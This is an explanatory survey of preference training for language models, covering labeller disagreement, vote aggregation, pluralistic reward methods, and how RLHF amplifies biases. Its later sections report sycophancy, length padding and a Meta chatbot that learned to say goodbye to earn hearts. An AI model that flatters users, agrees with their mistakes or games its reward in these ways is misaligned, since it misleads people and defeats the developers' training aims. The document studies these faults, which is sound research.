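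The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on subjects they considered important or controversial, and rated the answers. The preferences they had stated beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. A developer who asks people for their principles may therefore get different guidance from one who asks them to compare answers.

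In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item than usual. In one part, 123 labellers in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The researchers removed 19 labellers for poor work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation.

The majority verdict of these labellers differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34 per cent of conversations. On 30 per cent, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened on 4 per cent. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided result. The experts may have noticed dangers that the labellers missed, or they may have applied stricter standards, since the same team writes the guidelines for labellers.

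In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals, and Black participants as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves.

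Even so, people in the same group disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, far below 1, which would be perfect agreement.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement between labellers can be explained by their backgrounds. Across DICES and two other datasets, no single characteristic, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels for the same item. In DICES the maximum was 1.7 per cent. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

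### What aggregation does to a lasting split

If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, a majority vote among enough of them produces the same label as if everyone had preferred the first, and the training data then doesn't show that people disagreed.

Pooling all the individual choices keeps more information but can change which answer wins. Suppose someone asks whether a friend's business plan is good, and 100 labellers compare a blunt answer, a tactful one and an evasive one. Sixty of them value candour and rank the answers blunt, tactful, evasive. The other 40 value kindness and rank them tactful, evasive, blunt.

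| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer |
|---|---|
| Blunt or tactful | 60% |
| Blunt or evasive | 60% |
| Tactful or evasive | 100% |

The blunt answer wins both of its comparisons, but standard training on pooled comparisons ranks the tactful answer first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The Borda count is 70 per cent for the tactful answer (the average of 40 and 100), 60 per cent for the blunt one (60 and 60) and 20 per cent for the evasive one (40 and 0).

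Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures scores the tactful answer about 0.3 points above the blunt one, so the reward model would predict that 58 per cent of people prefer it to the blunt one, when only 40 per cent do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the fit makes this prediction less accurate to match the other two percentages more closely.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select such an option, as it does here. If the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training, the blunt answer would win, because the model would favour the answer that won the most pairs. The same 100 people's opinions can therefore produce either result, depending on whether the developer takes that vote first.

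#### Why the choice of comparisons matters

The tactful answer scores highest only because labellers also compare it with the evasive one. If the developer had collected only comparisons between the blunt and tactful answers, the blunt answer would have scored higher.

More generally, suppose the developer draws answers at random for comparison and a share c of them are evasive. If a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as a tie, the difference in Borda count is

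tactful − blunt = 0.4c − 0.1(1 − c)

This is positive only if c is above 0.2, so the tactful answer beats the blunt one only if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are evasive.

Language models often generate several versions of the same answer, so this share can depend on what the model tends to generate instead of what people prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and the choice of measure affects the result.

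The Borda result describes an ideal reward model, which has unlimited data and can give every answer any score. Real models have to score millions of answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simple version of such a model, an answer that every labeller prefers to another can still receive the lower score.

#### What comparisons leave out

The tactful answer may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour compromises that most people find acceptable, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. Comparisons alone can't settle which answer is better, because they don't measure how much the 40 people dislike bluntness.

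Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant would help users by 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but if they compared answers with and without it, 80 per cent would choose the one without. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

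Labellers who know the rule also have a reason to lie. If the 60 people who prefer the blunt answer claimed to like the evasive answer more than the tactful one, the tactful answer's Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and the blunt answer would win.

#### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Asking people to choose between answers also hides cases in which they would accept both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

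Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers each had majority support. Training on only the most popular answer would have discarded the others.

The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. On a stricter test, 21.5 per cent of prompts had several answers that all three people accepted.

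The written reasons are more informative. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and office customs, because it explained why the subject was sensitive. They may not have disagreed, but forcing them to choose one answer could have made it look as if they did.

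### Whether keeping disagreement improves a model

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 prompts and answers, an average of 3.1 per answer, and raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers. The researchers made five training sets, trained seven language models on each with direct preference optimisation, and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' new answers.

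| Training set | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 50 per cent more than majority voting did. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the full set contained three times as many ratings as answers. Requiring full agreement left only about 15 per cent of the answers, which could explain why that method did poorly.

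The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both give one rating per answer. Majority voting may still have had fewer usable answers, since three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, which leaves no majority. Averaging also preserves some of the minority's view. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

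The experiment is fairly good evidence that discarding minority ratings can waste useful information. It doesn't show that the resulting models represented people's different views, because the test measured toxicity by a single standard.

### Methods that keep disagreement

The simplest method is to train on soft labels, which record the proportion of people who chose each option. If 60 per cent prefer answer A, its soft label is 0.6, and a reward model that fits it exactly will score A 0.41 points above B. A majority vote would record the same split as 100 per cent for A. No finite gap between the scores can match that, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

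Another method is to predict each labeller's judgments separately. Muhumuza and colleagues compared both methods with majority voting on HateXplain. Their third model had a shared core and a separate output for each of 106 labellers, and they averaged these outputs at the end.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Separate labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when labellers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
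| Accuracy when labellers disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative was more accurate on disputed posts, although both were less confident in their mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be solved during labelling, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm. But accuracy is a poor way to judge these methods, because it requires a single correct label for each post and they were designed for posts that may not have one. Averaging the separate predictions also merges the differing views into one again.

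#### Juries and groups of reward models

A developer can instead choose whose judgements count. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and co-workers proposed in 2022, predicts how each labeller would judge a case and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide it. For a comment about a religious minority, the developer might give members of that minority half the seats on the jury. This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to justify it.

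Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies a similar idea to a language model's answers:

1. Train a small set of shared scoring functions on comparisons from many people. Describe each person by the weight they put on each function.
2. Have the language model write several different answers to a prompt.
3. Choose a jury of these personal reward models. Each ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner.
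4. When values change, collect comparisons from new people and estimate only their weights.

If one function happened to track candour and another kindness, Ana's reward model might give candour a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2, while Ben's might do the reverse. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. Personal reward models then need much less data from each person, although the shared functions can't capture a view that was missing from the original data.

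Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, in which the least popular answer drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. This keeps near-copies of an answer from splitting its support. The demonstration used simulated labellers from different centuries, so it shows how the method works but not whether real people would accept its decisions.

#### Reward models that express uncertainty

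Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. If some people love an answer and others hate it, the range is wide, and the developer can choose to penalise the answer for it.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A version of the new model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2.

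The labellers in this experiment disagreed partly because they had different instructions. The method can detect that an answer is contested even when nobody recorded why. But it doesn't identify the reason, so a wide range of scores is not evidence that the labellers had different values.

#### Objections

A person's background is a weak guide to what they think. When Wang and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a particular person would find a text offensive, adding the person's background raised average accuracy from 58.7 to at most 58.9 per cent. Background helped more in predicting the average judgment of a whole population, where the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128, because small group differences remain after individual quirks average out. We may therefore learn something about conservative men on average from a jury seat filled by a model of "a conservative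 man in his fifties", but very little about any one of them.

Small groups also provide little data. DICES includes only 13 multiracial labellers after the removals, and some age groups in Chua and colleagues' study had only one member. Aroyo and colleagues kept their categories broad so that each would have enough people for reliable comparisons. Narrower categories would describe the labellers better but make every estimate less certain.

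Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities help label hateful posts, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats can harm these labellers. They call for fair pay, content warnings and mental health support.

Some minority judgments are mistakes. If 40 per cent of labellers wrongly believe that a dose of medicine is safe, a soft label counts their error as a legitimate view. Mistakes are also hard to filter out. The DICES researchers removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but a person could sincerely believe that all 350 conversations were safe. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each labeller's answers so that other researchers can at least examine decisions about whom to remove.

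### Three roles a labeller can have

Whether a developer should preserve a 60/40 split depends on the labellers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

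| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | What to do with a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels | Usually treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree | Usually treat it as noise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement | Record the proportions |
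| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement | Apply a fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

A developer can give labellers different roles for different questions. The paper recommends that labellers extend the designers' judgment on matters of style, since a company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Labellers provide evidence about facts when judging whether a medicine's dose is correct, and about a community's views when judging whether a song lyric is offensive. Giving labellers the authority to decide suits political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a side or decline to answer.

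Authority is the hardest role to establish. A few crowd workers have no obvious right to decide for everyone else, so the paper requires a representative group and a company that agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. Representative groups are hard to recruit. Kirk and colleagues aimed for samples that matched the British and American populations, but the samples still differed in some ways from recent census data.

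Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. A company that recruits labellers to represent the public, then dismisses those who disagree with its researchers, will end up with labels that reflect its researchers' opinions. It may also appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with the public while keeping control for itself.

Instructions can leave labellers unsure of their role. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could have taken "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by community standards or in their own opinion. The paper suggests that such confusion may partly explain why labellers often agree so little. If so, some apparent conflicts of values are really problems with the instructions, and developers could reduce them by telling labellers whose standard to apply.

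## How preference training enlarges small biases

Labellers often share a mild preference, such as for lists or for answers that agree with the user. Even if this preference biases their labels only slightly, a model trained on those labels can show the same bias much more strongly. The bias can grow when the reward model is trained on the labels, and again when the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model.

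### How reward models come to rely on easy cues

Judging whether an answer about the benefits of exercise is accurate takes some knowledge, but seeing that it is long or has bullet points takes almost none. In ordinary preference data, length and quality are partly correlated because longer answers often contain more useful information. A reward model that can't judge the information can still predict many labels correctly by scoring longer answers higher. It will then also score padded answers higher, even when the labellers would have disliked them.

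Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for this with pairs of answers that differed as far as possible in only one cue. The cues were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each one, the researchers did the following:

1. They collected 100 questions. Those for sycophancy contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"
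2. They had a language model rewrite an answer to each question so that it exaggerated the cue.
3. They had the model rewrite that version again without the cue. Both answers in the pair had then been through rewriting, so its side effects would not distort the comparison.
4. They asked three people which answer in each pair was better, took the majority verdict, and compared it with the scores of four reward models.

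People slightly disliked the exaggerated cues, while the reward models tended to score them higher. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between a cue and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

Both correlations come from the altered pairs, so they don't compare the reward models with their training labels. To make that comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

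In the altered pairs, the reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5 per cent of the time. Some of that increase would occur even if a reward model had learned the 65.5 per cent preference exactly. Such a model would give a list about 0.64 extra points, so if two answers differed in nothing else, the one with the list would score higher every time. People liked the lists in the altered pairs too, so the list result is weak evidence of a fault. The jargon result is better evidence, because the models turned a slight lean in the training labels into a clear preference that the people in the test did not share. But those people were probably not the ones who had labelled the Skywork data, and they may have had different tastes.

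### How optimisation enlarges a gap in scores

The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. As with InstructGPT, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

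new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and is used because the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For any two answers, training multiplies the old odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

Suppose labellers choose one of two equally good wordings 52.4 per cent of the time. Researchers have found a split this small in people's taste in words. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives a gap of 0.096 points between the two wordings. The odds of the preferred wording then rise by a factor of about 2.6 (exp(0.96)) if β is 0.1, and about 25 (exp(3.2)) if β is 0.03.

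| Share of answers with the preferred wording before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 72% | 96% |

When β is 1 and both wordings start out equally common, the trained model uses the favoured wording 52.4 per cent of the time, the same rate at which labellers chose it. Smaller values of β exaggerate the preference.

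This example only illustrates the formula. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and real answers differ in many ways that affect their scores. The value of β also means little by itself, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used a β of 0.02 in a real run, so small values are not unusual, but its reward model's scores may have been on a different scale.

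The formula also shows which behaviours training will make more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a behaviour becomes more common if, among the original model's answers, it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β). This can happen even when the behaviour has a lower average reward than the alternative. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in 100 get 0, and one unusually persuasive answer gets 3. If β is 1, training makes corrections more common. If β is 0.2, the rare persuasive answers outweigh all the others, and agreement ends up about 220 times as likely as correction.

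### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-known bias that researchers have traced to preference data, partly because OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 for flattering users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and calculated how well each feature predicted the labellers' choice.

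Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer labellers would prefer, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that they would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

The effect of optimisation was less clear. The researchers used Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so this stage could not have been its only source.

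Sharma and colleagues tested the same reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the convincing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

#### More recent measurements

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with a claim the user had made.

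| The preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment they chose it 52 per cent of the time, almost the same split as in the worked example.

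Agreement is often the right response, and many of these preferences were for answers that agreed with valid claims. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences are a weaker explanation for sycophancy than many people have assumed. But they add that labels rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to agree in general, just as labels rewarding informative answers can teach it to write long ones.

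They also measured how agreement grows during training, using AI judges rather than these human labels. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that suppressed it. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent. This is direct evidence that optimisation can enlarge a bias, but the growth was far smaller than in the worked example. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

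Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores predict when optimisation will make a model agree more often with users' mistakes. For questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a growing pool of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The test supports their account of optimisation, but it doesn't establish that labellers caused the higher scores.

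Labellers could have encouraged sycophancy by judging answers to their own questions. Someone who does this may favour a reply that repeats their own misconception, whereas an independent labeller is less likely to share it. Nobody has yet tested whether using independent labellers would reduce sycophancy.

Sycophancy remains common in finished models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a user's stated opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families. Such figures depend heavily on the test. A model that changes a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", for example, may be unreliable rather than sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five methods of measuring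 sycophancy, and none of the studies it reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic.

### Long answers

A bias towards longer answers can also pass from labels to model behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people tend to rate longer answers more highly, reward models learn this pattern, and language models then raise their scores by writing more without being more helpful or accurate. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites Singhal and co-workers, who found that reward gains during RLHF came largely from longer answers and traced this to the reward models.

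The training algorithm may also make answers longer, separately from any bias in the labels. *Beyond Passing Tests* also cites evidence that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can lengthen answers, especially wrong ones. This happens even in training on problems with checkable answers, which uses no preference labels.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones. The wrong answer and one correct answer averaged under 200 words, and the other correct answer was padded to about 480. Padding the correct answer made an older model, based on a system called DeBERTa, more likely to score it above the wrong one, but made several newer models less likely to do so. The newer models' developers had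 selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Attempts to remove the biases

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs, had GPT-4o add a cue such as jargon to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep scoring that answer lower. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so training them against these cues widened the gap.

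Fein and colleagues avoided retraining. Just before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these numbers over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, that represents length. They then removed that direction from every answer:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h measures how far the answer points in the direction of length, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α at 1, the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models slipped only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

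The same method had mixed effects on confidence. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher if it was stated directly than if it began with an admission of uncertainty. InstructGPT's contractors may have encouraged the opposite habit. The researchers also measured whether each reward model gave higher scores to expressions of high confidence mainly when the answer was correct. Removing the direction for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently because confidence had carried useful information there. Removing only half of the direction avoided this drop.

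The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models otherwise got right, the models scored the wrong answer higher 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to score the user's answer higher when it was right.

#### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a reward model can also make the language model more prone to a different fault. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers.

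| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Hedging takes up words, so a model can shorten its answers by leaving it out. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the shift. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have thought the correction had worked.

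Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed set of answers cannot establish whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The developer also has to examine what the language model writes after training, and measure biases other than the one being corrected. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded, though some may have. Twelve of the works reported better answers after optimisation, but didn't measure whether other biases had grown.

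Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a mistaken user, using the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the two-answer example, the penalty would be 0.096 points, which cancels the gap. They have not tested the proposal in training. The method needs a reliable way to detect the user's mistake and the model's agreement, and a language model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

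### Biases that come from elsewhere

Preference training can also reduce the effect of labellers' mistakes, because a reward model averages out the independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the effects of labellers' moods would average out too, if they varied independently around a stable preference.

Some biases come from pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of text before any preference training. Developers normally build a reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models, built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the Llama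 version to "freedom".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the same kind of difference. It narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking, and removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Even then, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The experiments mainly covered single-word answers and two groups of values, so other inherited biases may need more or less data. But the finding means that a reward model's preferences may differ from those of its labellers. Pretraining also affects the language model directly, because the formula for the optimum starts from each answer's probability before preference training.

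Sycophancy can also increase after training, in response to the content of a conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a paragraph describing that person. A matching description placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A long earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality raised it by about 2 points, even when that person was not the user, while a long conversation about science, mathematics and programming lowered it slightly. The models' parameters didn't change, so preference labels alone can't explain these effects, though they may help explain why the effects were larger in some models than in others.

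## Chatbot users' reactions as a training reward

Most reward models are trained on comparisons that a company has asked people to make between answers. Companies can also use reactions from their chatbots' users, who press a heart or a thumb under an answer they like. These labels cost almost nothing and come from the people the chatbot serves. But very few users react. Those who do have usually seen only one answer, so their reactions don't form ordinary preference pairs.

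### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can hold a finger on a message and select a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta turned these hearts into a reward:

1. Meta collected a million chatbot messages, each with up to ten turns of conversation. It labelled a message 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not.
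2. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a random million would contain about 1,000 hearts. A model could then be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting no heart. Meta therefore raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 per cent.
3. It trained a model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart, and used this probability as the answer's score.
4. It trained three versions of a chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on a reward for safety. These two rewards came from hired labellers' comparisons. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

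A reward model can be trained without comparisons and lose little accuracy. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's pairs of more and less helpful answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs.

Meta then assigned users at random to the three chatbots, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate sets of test prompts.

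| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare, rising from about 100 per 100,000 messages to about 128 with the larger weight. That increase is much too big to be chance. The increase with the smaller weight is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 19 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

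Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent for the smaller weight and 16 per cent for the larger. Percentages mean little here, because these scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that labellers would prefer the original chatbot's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

The small loss of safety is probably related to refusals. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Meta tried removing such examples from the training data, but this helped only slightly, and Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate. The paper's summary says the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a generous reading of the results in the table.

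#### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The heart model learned this association, which in turn trained the chatbot to say goodbye. It replied to one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the version trained with the larger weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

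Farewells accompany user satisfaction only because satisfied users have finished talking. Once a chatbot says goodbye to earn heart reactions, its farewells no longer indicate satisfaction.

Meta's reason for choosing hearts has the same problem. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. But people who like a chatbot will probably both press hearts and come back. Getting them to press more hearts would not necessarily make them return, and Han and colleagues suspect that the goodbyes may make them less likely to.

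Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Meta expected it to improve only tone and style.

### Why reactions mislead

Meta had similar problems with the character chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing a comment about the answer. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward, because a reaction depends on many things besides the quality of the answer.

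Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question. Suppose someone wants a birthday message, the chatbot asks who it is for, and the user gives a thumbs-up only to the finished message. The question improved the message, but it appears in the data as a response that nobody liked. A model trained on such data learns to give long answers rather than ask useful questions.

As with the hearts, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the models learned to favour flattery. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

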